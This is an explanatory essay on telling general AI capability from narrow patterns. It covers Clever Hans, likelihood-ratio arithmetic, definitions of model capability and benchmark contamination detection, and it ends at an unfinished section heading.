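# Whether an AI model's correct answers show a general capability or a narrow pattern

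## Two explanations of a correct answer

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system answers a test question correctly, there are two broad explanations. The system may have a general capability, which would also help it answer other questions of the same kind, in other wordings and under other conditions. Or it may have learned a narrow pattern that yields correct answers only within a small set of questions, wordings or conditions. Both can produce the same test results, so evaluators need further evidence to tell them apart. Psychologists faced the same problem with a horse more than a century ago.

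### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, who showed him for free every day in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. Asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine, then ten, for 9/10. He also gave the factors of 28, spelled words using a numbered table of letters, and answered questions about calendar dates. The fullest record is *Clever Hans* (1911), the translation of a 1907 German book by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who solved the case.

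In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse Hans in two sessions of more than four hours each. Most of his answers were right, and one member had already obtained forty correct answers in eight days. The group found no trickery and asked for a proper scientific study. It took no position on whether the horse could think, though many people read its statement as saying that he could. The sessions could hardly have settled the question, because Hans would have tapped the right number whether he was calculating or stopping at a sign from somebody who knew the answer, and such a person was nearly always there. More correct answers obtained under the same conditions would not have shown which explanation was right.

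Pfungst looked for conditions under which a horse that could calculate would behave differently from one that read signs. In October and November 1904, he and Stumpf asked Hans questions that nobody present could answer. They held up cards so that only the horse saw the numeral. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that fatigue or a bad mood could not account for a difference.

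| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

In the next test, the questioner knew the answer and stood within hearing, and blinders changed only whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see and in 2 of the 35 where he could not. Such a control works only if it removes the cue, and an earlier attempt with smaller blinders had failed to ensure this. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered around the edge, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that the horse needed no visual sign.

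Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. They leaned forward slightly to see the hoof, which made Hans start tapping, and they unknowingly jerked their heads up a tiny amount when he reached the right number. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20.

Von Osten explained the failures by saying that the horse could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and lost respect for that person. With this addition, the theory of a thinking horse predicts failure too, so the failures no longer count against it. He also had an explanation for the failures with blinders. The forced 20 is harder to explain away. When asked for 13, the horse tapped 20, stopping exactly when the questioner straightened up, and lost respect gives no reason for it to do that.

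Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the horse's name. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on medical speech recordings, defines the Clever Hans effect as strong performance based on features that are irrelevant to the task but happen to correlate with the correct label. In recordings used to detect dementia, for instance, the recording conditions can carry a strong signal unrelated to the speech itself. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that controlling for such alternative strategies is perhaps the most important principle of testing, and she thinks AI evaluators largely ignore it.

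### Models, benchmarks and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. Developers train it with an automatic procedure rather than writing its rules by hand. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a very large body of text, called the training data. Further training on conversations and tasks usually follows. Test data are the questions that evaluators use afterwards, and they usually intend these to be questions that were not in its training.

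A benchmark, like a school exam, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right under one fixed setup. The results can have large consequences. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces part of the long slump in AI research after 1987 to poor results on one speech benchmark, and part of the revival in 2012 to good results on an image benchmark.

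Many current tests go beyond question and answer and evaluate agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools, seeing what happened and deciding what to do next. The environment is the world the agent acts in during the test, including what it sees, which actions it has and how success is marked. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. These terms are not all standard yet. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, was asking the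 public in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* which terms the field should standardize.

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2011 test meant to measure common sense, shows how a language model can answer correctly by using a narrow pattern. In one item, a storm brings a tree down through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The model must choose whether "it" means the tree or the roof. A person uses some knowledge of storms and houses, but a model could choose "roof" because that word appears with "repaired" in text far more often than "tree" does. Ananya reports in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that the model RoBERTa scored above 80% on this benchmark in some cases. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave it nonsensical versions of the sentences, which a human would not be expected to answer correctly.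 It still scored at least 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model could get some of the answers from word associations, but this result doesn't show how much of its original score they explain.

Both explanations can also apply to the same model on the same test. Mitchell and colleagues gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. They asked for both the rule and the new grid. When a model's grid was right, its stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the concept the puzzle was about. Scoring only the grids would have counted these answers as correct too. The figures are rough because a model's stated rule may differ from whatever produced its grid.

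### How far a result separates the two

A result separates two hypotheses only as far as they predict it with different probability. In terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the capability is general ÷ probability of the result if the pattern is narrow)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If both hypotheses predict 95% correct on a benchmark's original items, ten correct answers out of ten have a probability of about 60% under either one, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. More items of the same kind wouldn't change them either, which was the problem with the September sessions in Berlin.

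An evaluator can alter the items so that the narrow pattern often fails. If a model with the general capability would answer 90% of the altered items correctly and a model with only the narrow pattern would answer 30%, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the general capability by 3, and five correct answers out of five multiply them by 3^5 = 243. An evaluator who started at even odds would end at 243 to 1 in favor of the general capability, and one who started out thinking the narrow pattern was 100 times more likely would end at about 2.4 to 1. A wrong answer shifts the odds more than a correct one here, because it multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Four correct out of five therefore give a factor of about 12, and three out of five give about 0.55, which slightly favors the narrow pattern.

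The same arithmetic applies to Hans. If a horse that can read numerals gets 98% right whoever is watching, and a horse that reads people's cues gets 10% right when nobody present knows the answer, then a single miss under those conditions multiplies the odds in favor of cue-reading by 0.90/0.02, or 45.

The factor of 243 assumes that the five answers are independent. This means that, under either hypothesis, success on one item doesn't change the probability of success on the next. Altered items often violate this assumption. If an evaluator takes one word problem and changes the names and numbers five times, all five items share a template, and a model that has learned a trick for that template will get all five right. If getting one item right always means getting the others right, five correct answers provide only as much evidence as one, and the factor is 3. If the items come from two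 such templates, it is 9.

Even a small chance that the test items share a template greatly weakens the evidence from correct answers. The table below assumes some chance that the five items are linked, so that the model gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. That chance is the same under both hypotheses, and if the items are not linked, they are independent.

| Chance that the five items stand or fall together | Factor from five correct out of five |
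|---|---|
| 0% | 243 |
| 1% | 110 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 3 |

The fall is steep because a narrow pattern has only about a 1 in 400 chance of five separate lucky hits, so a single lucky template soon becomes the more likely way for it to pass. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends diverse items because they reduce the risk that shared quirks affect the result. In its report AI 800-3, NIST fitted a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression, to the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. The method estimates the difficulty of individual items and shows where the variation in scores comes from. This gives evaluators a better idea of how uncertain a score is, but the method cannot estimate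 what a narrow pattern would have scored.

The 30% in the example is usually the hard number to get, because "narrow pattern" covers many different hypotheses, and each implies its own prediction for each altered item. Pfungst overlooked this when he wrote that a correct answer to a question nobody present could answer would have to come from a rational process. Two writers had proposed in 1904 that Hans worked by mechanical memory, and a horse that had memorized the number of taps for each card would have passed that test as easily as one that understood numbers. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer separates sign-reading from the other explanations, but to separate memory from arithmetic, Pfungst would have needed a different test, such as sums that Hans had never practiced. Evaluators of language models likewise have to test the rival explanations one at a time.

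### Two errors in a safety decision

Developers and governments use scores to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs. They can credit a model with a capability it lacks or miss one it has, and the harm depends on what the capability is for. If a model that checks other AI systems' code for sabotage got its good score from a narrow pattern, the people relying on it have no protection against unfamiliar kinds of sabotage. With a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the worse mistake is to miss it and release the model without safeguards. Crediting a model with a dangerous ability it lacks is less alarming, but it still costs money and draws attention away from real risks.

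A low score therefore needs explaining as much as a high one does. The prompt or harness may not suit the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators can badly underestimate abilities that a model doesn't show under default settings, and asks them to run experiments to bring those abilities out. These experiments can also overfit, meaning that the prompts are tuned so closely to the test items that the score is too high. The marking may also be at fault. Anthropic describes a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, but was marked on the assumption that the script would be in one particular location. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. When a leading model fails a task on all of many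 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting a fault in the task before a lack of ability in the model.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* connects these faults to safety decisions. OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether and how to deploy a model. It warns that flawed evaluations can give a false picture of capabilities and so misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its audit of one coding benchmark found some tests strict enough to reject working code and others lax enough to pass incomplete code, so the same benchmark could produce both errors.

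How much evidence is enough depends on which error would do more harm. Suppose an evaluator starts at 1,000 to 1 against a model having some dangerous capability, then sees it succeed on five altered tasks that are truly independent. With the factor of 243 from above, the probability that the capability is general rises to about 20%. That is too low to announce that the model has it, but high enough to justify precautions if the harm would be severe. A 20% chance would not justify relying on a capability meant to catch sabotage.

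## What it means for a model to have a capability

Odds of 243 to 1 that a model has a general capability mean little without a definition of what having one involves. A capability covers untested items as well as the ones that produced the score. Psychologists and philosophers have dealt with the same problem of inferring ability from a limited set of tests in people and animals, and evaluators have adopted two of their accounts. One separates competence from performance, and the other defines an ability by what would happen if the system tried.

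### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what somebody does with that knowledge on a given occasion. English speakers sometimes get a past tense wrong although they know the right form, and they lose track of sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. Someone who has never learned Mandarin, by contrast, fails to understand it because they lack the knowledge.

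The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as they already do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they don't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects floating without support, they stared longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected things to fall. Allowing for physical limits can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to one, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Because he was signing, his vocal tract could not explain much of this failure.

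Firestone describes image-recognition networks that labeled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle", which seems less absurd given that they could only choose from a fixed list of labels. People restricted to a few of those labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. But nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, and neither blurred vision nor a shortage of labels could explain this. Firestone took this failure to be a real difference between people and the networks of the time.

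Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence so that it doesn't depend on a model "knowing" anything. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. By this definition, a student who can solve equations only in a quiet room is competent, because tolerating noise isn't part of algebra. But "ideal" conditions could also include having the worked solutions open on the desk, and a student who succeeds that way may have no competence at all. The definition therefore needs some way to exclude help that does the task.

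### What "trying" can mean for a model

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that most machine-learning researchers implicitly hold that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt. This view allows for conditions that help a model use an ability, as a quiet room helps a student in an exam, but it also allows for conditions that supply the answer, as worked solutions would. For example, if a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will probably give the correct answer without doing any addition.

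Their own definition adds a condition. A model can do X if there are background conditions under which, reliably across the tasks that make up X, it succeeds if it tries. The model needs no intentions for this. It counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X, and they propose a behavioral test for that:

1. When an evaluator changes something that matters to X, the output changes.
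2. When an evaluator changes something that doesn't matter to X, the output stays the same.

A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to answer 57 fails the first part of this test, because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 may produce 57 by luck, but it fails the second part, because its answer will often change when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model can also be trying to add without succeeding, as when it consistently answers 56 to 23 + 34 and 57 to 24 + 34.

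To apply the definition, an evaluator runs many tasks under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying, and measures the success rate among the rest. A high rate under any one set of conditions means that the model can do X. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting this result if the evaluator discarded most of the outputs.

The test has gaps. In translation, almost any edit to the input matters, so there may be no harmless change to make. A behavioral test also can't distinguish two processes that always give the same output, which is one reason to examine a model's inner workings too. Safety training raises another problem. Harding and Sharadin think it mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves intact its ability to do them when it tries. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to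 try, it would seem natural to say that the training had removed the ability, even though "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. As a possible repair, Harding and Sharadin suggest requiring that the model could succeed through some action it has a real chance of taking.

### A table of every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour of typing. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster. So whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

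Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and his machine has a stronger claim to capability. He grants that it has the capacity to give sensible replies, unlike a two-way radio, which only relays replies that someone else is composing. It also seems to meet Harding and Sharadin's definition, since it reliably gives sensible replies that depend on what the judge types. Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new cases. This objection applies to any table with gaps, but a complete table has no new cases within its range. Block's machine can converse for an hour but cannot reply after that. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, places the defect in the machine's linguistic behavior rather than its inner processes. If that is right, a thorough enough examination of its behavior might reveal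 the defect.

Nobody could build the machine by ordinary means. Block considers an estimate that it would need about 10^1500 stored conversations, and replies that logical possibility is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence. But size matters a great deal when an evaluator is asking whether an actual model might be working from stored answers.

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person in a room who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and looks up their sums. There are (10^10)^20 = 10^200 possible lists, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so a complete table is impossible. A table with 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what people could build, would contain a randomly chosen list with probability 10^-180. A short pamphlet could replace the complete table, since it needs only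 the sums of single digits and a few procedures for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argues that someone who memorized the pamphlet would really be adding, even if they had never heard of addition.

Evaluators can choose test items from a set too large for a model to have stored every answer. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have stored all the sums. If it can add random lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, it can't be relying on stored answers to whole problems.

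A pocket calculator resembles the pamphlet more than the table. Its method may differ from a person's, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that a different method is no reason to deny competence. They call the opposite view mechanistic chauvinism. A calculator can add any numbers that fit on its display, but it can't work out the price of a coat from a word problem in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Whether it can do arithmetic therefore depends on whether arithmetic includes word problems.

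### A model that needs one particular harness

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which takes in text fragments and assigns a score to each possible next fragment. They treat everything around that function, including the harness, as background conditions. On this view, a model that succeeds with only one harness still has the ability, as long as it is trying and the harness isn't doing the task for it. If a model gets sums right only when its harness includes a calculator, it can turn a question into a calculation and use the result, but its correct answers don't show that it can add, because the calculator does the adding.

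The boundary between a model and its harness, the software around it, is largely a convention. Anything that evaluators hold fixed in every test can reasonably count as part of the model, and a very elaborate harness may in effect create a new model. Where to draw the boundary depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. A company that sells a model inside one harness needs to know what the two can do together, while a government worried about theft needs to know what the model could do in any harness a thief might build.

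Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a general ability from an ability in one deployment. If a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the filtered product could not produce hate speech, but the model inside it still could. The student from the quiet room has a general ability to solve equations but can't solve them on a building site. Only tests can settle how often success with one harness carries over to another.

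### "General" over what range?

A formal definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes the range explicit. Let Q be a distribution of tasks, P a distribution of prompts and m(q, p) the model's result on task q with prompt p. The capability is present if

average of m(q, p) over Q and P ≥ τ

where τ is a baseline that the average has to clear by a significant margin, and small changes in wording must not upset the result.

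Suppose a model gets 99% of two-digit sums right and no ten-digit sums. If 95% of the sums in Q have two digits and the rest have ten, it averages about 94%. If half have two digits, it averages 49.5%. With a baseline of 80%, an evaluator using the first mix reports that the model can add, and one using the second reports that it can't. Anyone who claims that a capability is general therefore has to specify the range of tasks and conditions. Even then, an average can hide a complete failure in one part of the range, as the 94% average hides the failure on ten-digit sums. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) avoids this by defining a capability as a stable pattern of results over groups of items with similar conditions. On this definition, a single failed item doesn't amount to a missing capability.

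### From a failed variant to a missing capability

Evaluators often probe the range by altering a task. If the model then fails, they may conclude that it never had the capability. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The model succeeds on the original task and fails on the variant.
2. A model with the capability would succeed on the variant if it also had everything else that the variant requires.
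3. This model has everything else that the variant requires.
4. Therefore it lacks the capability, and something narrower produced its earlier successes.

The conclusion follows, but the third premise, which evaluators often leave unstated, is the one most open to doubt. A dispute over letter puzzles shows why. In these puzzles, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at such analogies. Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then found that the models did worse with a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues answered that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf, who recount the dispute, point out that people have to keep count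 too, but can look back at the alphabet on the page.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use "task demands" to mean challenges unrelated to the ability a test is supposed to measure. Removing them makes the test a purer measure of that ability, which isn't always the same as making it easier. In an arithmetic test, for example, putting a sum into a story adds a task demand, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

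They compared more and less demanding versions of the same tests. In the more demanding version of the coat puzzle, a model had to write out the price. In the other, it only had to give the correct price a higher probability than the tempting wrong one. For grammar, it either had to say which of two sentences was better or only had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. Scores were lower on the more demanding versions across analogies, trick problems like the coat puzzle, word prediction and grammar, and the gap was largest for models that were smaller or had less training. Comparing a small model with a large one on a demanding test could therefore overstate the difference in their underlying ability.

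Millière and Rathkopf add two other causes of failure. A model may fail because it doesn't get enough computation. For example, one experimental model filled a gap in a sentence with the wrong word after a few internal steps but with the right word after more steps. A network may also fail because old memorized answers still interfere with a general method it has learned.

Unequal test conditions can also make a comparison between models and people misleading. In one study of nested sentences, people did better than models, but only the people had instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related concern that researchers may excuse people's mistakes as slips while counting every mistake against a model.

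The objection has its own weakness, because someone can always think of another demand to explain a failure after the fact. Von Osten did this when he said his horse failed because it had lost respect for the questioner. Such an excuse deserves weight only if it leads to a test. To test whether counting caused the failure with the shuffled alphabet, an evaluator can print each letter's position in the prompt and try again. Success would show that premise 3 was false. Another failure would rule out counting as an excuse and strengthen the original argument, as Nim's failure at sign language did. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) generalizes this test by having evaluators measure a model on a task without help, then with correct answers to the preliminary steps, and then with false ones.

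Lowering a test's demands can also change what it measures. If a model only has to choose between the correct price of the coat and a wrong one, it can succeed half the time by guessing. Reliably choosing the correct price shows that the model can tell the two apart, but doesn't show that it could find the price without being given the options. A demand that is irrelevant to one claim may also be central to another. For example, output format matters a lot when the claim is that a model can fill in medical forms, but has little to do with whether it has learned English grammar.

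### Can, cannot and reliably does

People use "capable" and "not capable" for claims that need quite different evidence.

One untainted success may be enough to show that a model can do something, depending on how likely the success would be without the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing a single test does not establish a capacity. That is plainly right for a question with four options, where guessing works a quarter of the time. The warning is less convincing if a model writes a working attack on a software flaw that nobody had described before, because luck is a very unlikely explanation and there was no published answer to copy. The evaluator still has to check that nobody supplied the answer and that the attack works. Even then, the success shows only that the model can do this in at least one case, with at least one setup, though that can be enough to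 make a decision about a dangerous capability.

It is much harder to show that a model cannot do a task than that it can. Suppose a model fails 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing every time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't comfortably rule out that rate. At a 3% success rate, an attacker with another 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accordingly places tasks that a model solves occasionally between the practically impossible and the reliably solvable, and includes the computing budget in the definition.

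Those 100 failures also cover only one setup. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a model that couldn't answer in the format required by a test about other people's false beliefs, but might still show the ability in the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or direct intervention on the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training. An attempt to show absence therefore has to vary the prompts, tools, harness and computing budget. Refusals don't count as evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin also suggest a small amount of further training, because success after so little would be indirect evidence that the ability was already there. If all of this fails, the evaluator has shown that a certain amount of effort could not bring the ability out, but someone with more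 money or a better idea might still manage it.

To show that a model reliably does something, an evaluator needs its success rate across the conditions in which people will use it, weighted by how often those conditions occur. Refusals and off-topic answers count as failures in this rate. If a model tries to do what the user wants on 600 of 1,000 requests and succeeds on 570, it succeeds 95% of the time when it tries and 57% of the time overall. The 95% figure supports the claim that the model can do the task, but a customer who depends on it will care more about the 57% figure.

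A system can also be reliable in one place without having the general ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine that an auctioneer employs a man named Kevin to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin can't detect forgeries in general, but he has memorized the correct label for every vase that comes through the auction house. His record there will be excellent, but the auctioneer can't use it to predict how he would do with an unfamiliar vase.

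## Answers the model has already seen

Kevin got the vases right because he had memorized their labels. A language model can memorize the answers to a public test in the same way, since its training data include much of the internet, where many tests are posted with their answers. Evaluators use the word "contamination" for a model's exposure to a test's questions or answers, whether in training or during the test itself.

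### When prior exposure counts as contamination

Exposure is most direct when the training data contain a test question and its answer word for word. The data may instead contain a paraphrase, a translation, or a problem that looks different but has the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls this last kind a semantic duplicate. One of its examples is a test item that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, when the training data include someone else's code for the same task. Related discussion is a less direct form of exposure. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) mentions blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions that preserve a problem's structure.

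Every test-taker needs ordinary knowledge of the subject. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that prior access to material becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score without using the capability the score is supposed to show. They imagine a private test in clinical genetics whose questions come from published case reports. Even if the questions never leak, a model that has read the reports may remember which gene caused each illness. That memory is legitimate if the score is supposed to show that the model knows the literature, but it is contamination if the score is supposed to show that the model can work out the cause of a new patient's illness. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, nor would it stop an agent from looking up the answers during the test.

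A model may also have seen an answer without scoring higher because of it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) directly measured how much exposure to answers raises scores, using 2,048 small programming tasks that each offered four plausible values. Nothing in a task indicated which value was right, so a model that hadn't been told could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, gave each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. Without exposure, they scored about 25%, the rate for guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and most of that gain remained after paraphrasing. The size of the gain depends on Singh's training settings, so it doesn't carry over to other models. But even though the training data gave each answer 64 times, 32 in each of two formats, the copies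 got most of the tasks they had seen answers to wrong.

Exposure to real benchmarks can have a similar effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares versions of a small model trained on different data. A version trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three full copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, 10.8 points higher than a version trained on 15,000 ordinary examples. A version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test items scored higher still, averaging 61.2%.

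### Looking for traces in the data and the model

If a developer publishes its training data, evaluators can search it for test items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data for Olmo 3, an open model, including all of its later training data and a 1% sample of the earlier data. They found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word. The Olmo team has since fixed this error. Semantic duplicates, which have the same meaning as a test item but different wording, were far more widespread. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually clean their data by removing documents that share long runs of text with a test. None of the cleaning methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

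Most developers keep their training data private, so evaluators have to examine the model instead. The most direct method is to give the model the start of a test item, or just its identification number, ask for the rest verbatim, and compare the reply with the original. A match is evidence that the model has seen the item only if the model couldn't have worked out the missing part from what it was given.

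*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gets around that difficulty by checking whether models write out test items that the prompt doesn't contain. The researchers used base models, which have not yet had further training on conversations. They gave each model several solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the typo "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question and the reference answer both matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

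| Base model | Share of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, written out | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |

The last column is deliberately harsh. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, although the model could perhaps have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The leaked items may account for the whole difference between the two averages or for almost none of it. A model may also have seen problems that it fails to recite. Under the same strict rule, ERNIE reproduced almost all of HumanEval but only 6.1% of HumanEval+, an extended version of the same benchmark.

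A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files to make copies easier to detect. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop any document that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to complete the code. Since the code is too random to guess, a model that succeeds must have been trained on text containing it. But people who quote a test question on a blog usually leave the code out, so both the developers' search and the evaluators' test miss that copy. A model might also have learned the code from a page about canary strings without ever seeing the test.

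In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) test whether a model has memorized a text. They have the model predict the next piece of the text, first from the preceding text alone and then with similar documents placed in front of it. The extra documents usually improve predictions for an unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt them for a memorized one. For a patent from one model's training data, they corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, while for a patent from 2025 they corrected 10 and spoiled 1. The method worked well on 11 open models with known training data, giving a collection the model had trained on a higher contamination score than an unseen one about 95% of the time. It did not work on leading models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. Three Chinese models did continue it, but their results for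 texts they had probably seen were much like those for texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that a strong model already predicts common text so well that extra documents change little.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

Developers often state a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. An evaluator can sort test items by publication date and compare the model's accuracy before and after the cutoff. Lower accuracy on the newer items suggests that the older ones leaked into the training data, although the newer items may also be harder.

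Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that the drop after a model's cutoff depends on how the questions are written. They removed phrases from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked models to fill in the blanks. Most models did worse on papers from after their cutoff, in one case by about 5 points. The researchers also had a language model write multi-step problems from the theorems in similar papers, and eight models did about 2 points better on the problems from after their cutoffs. Rewording the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, also removed a drop that earlier researchers had reported.

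So a model may have read the source material and still show no drop, which makes the comparison a poor way to detect exposure. The team used 40 papers that were certainly in one open model's training data to confirm that this can happen. They estimated which training documents most influenced each answer, and the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the multi-step ones. If there is no drop because the exposure barely affected the answers, an evaluator who only wants to know whether to trust the score has less to worry about.

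Evaluators can avoid relying on dates by writing a twin of an old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a public set of school word problems from 2021. They had people write new problems without help from any language model, and kept 1,205 that matched the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. They called the new set GSM1k. Then they checked the match:

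- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models with training data from before GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

The two sets match so closely that greater difficulty is unlikely to explain a lower score on the new one. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models of 2024 showed hardly any gap. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorizing some answers.

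Later work has exposed two limits of this method. A twin is uncontaminated only while it stays private, and the team had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest. Contamination can also raise scores on both the original test and its twin. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on that half, and by the same amount on the other half, for which it had seen no duplicates. If practice on half a benchmark helps equally with the rest, it would probably also help with a well-matched twin, and the evaluator would see no gap between the scores. The model did not improve on a separate test of detective stories, but this is weak evidence that the gain was narrow, because its accuracy on that test was close to chance.

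### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

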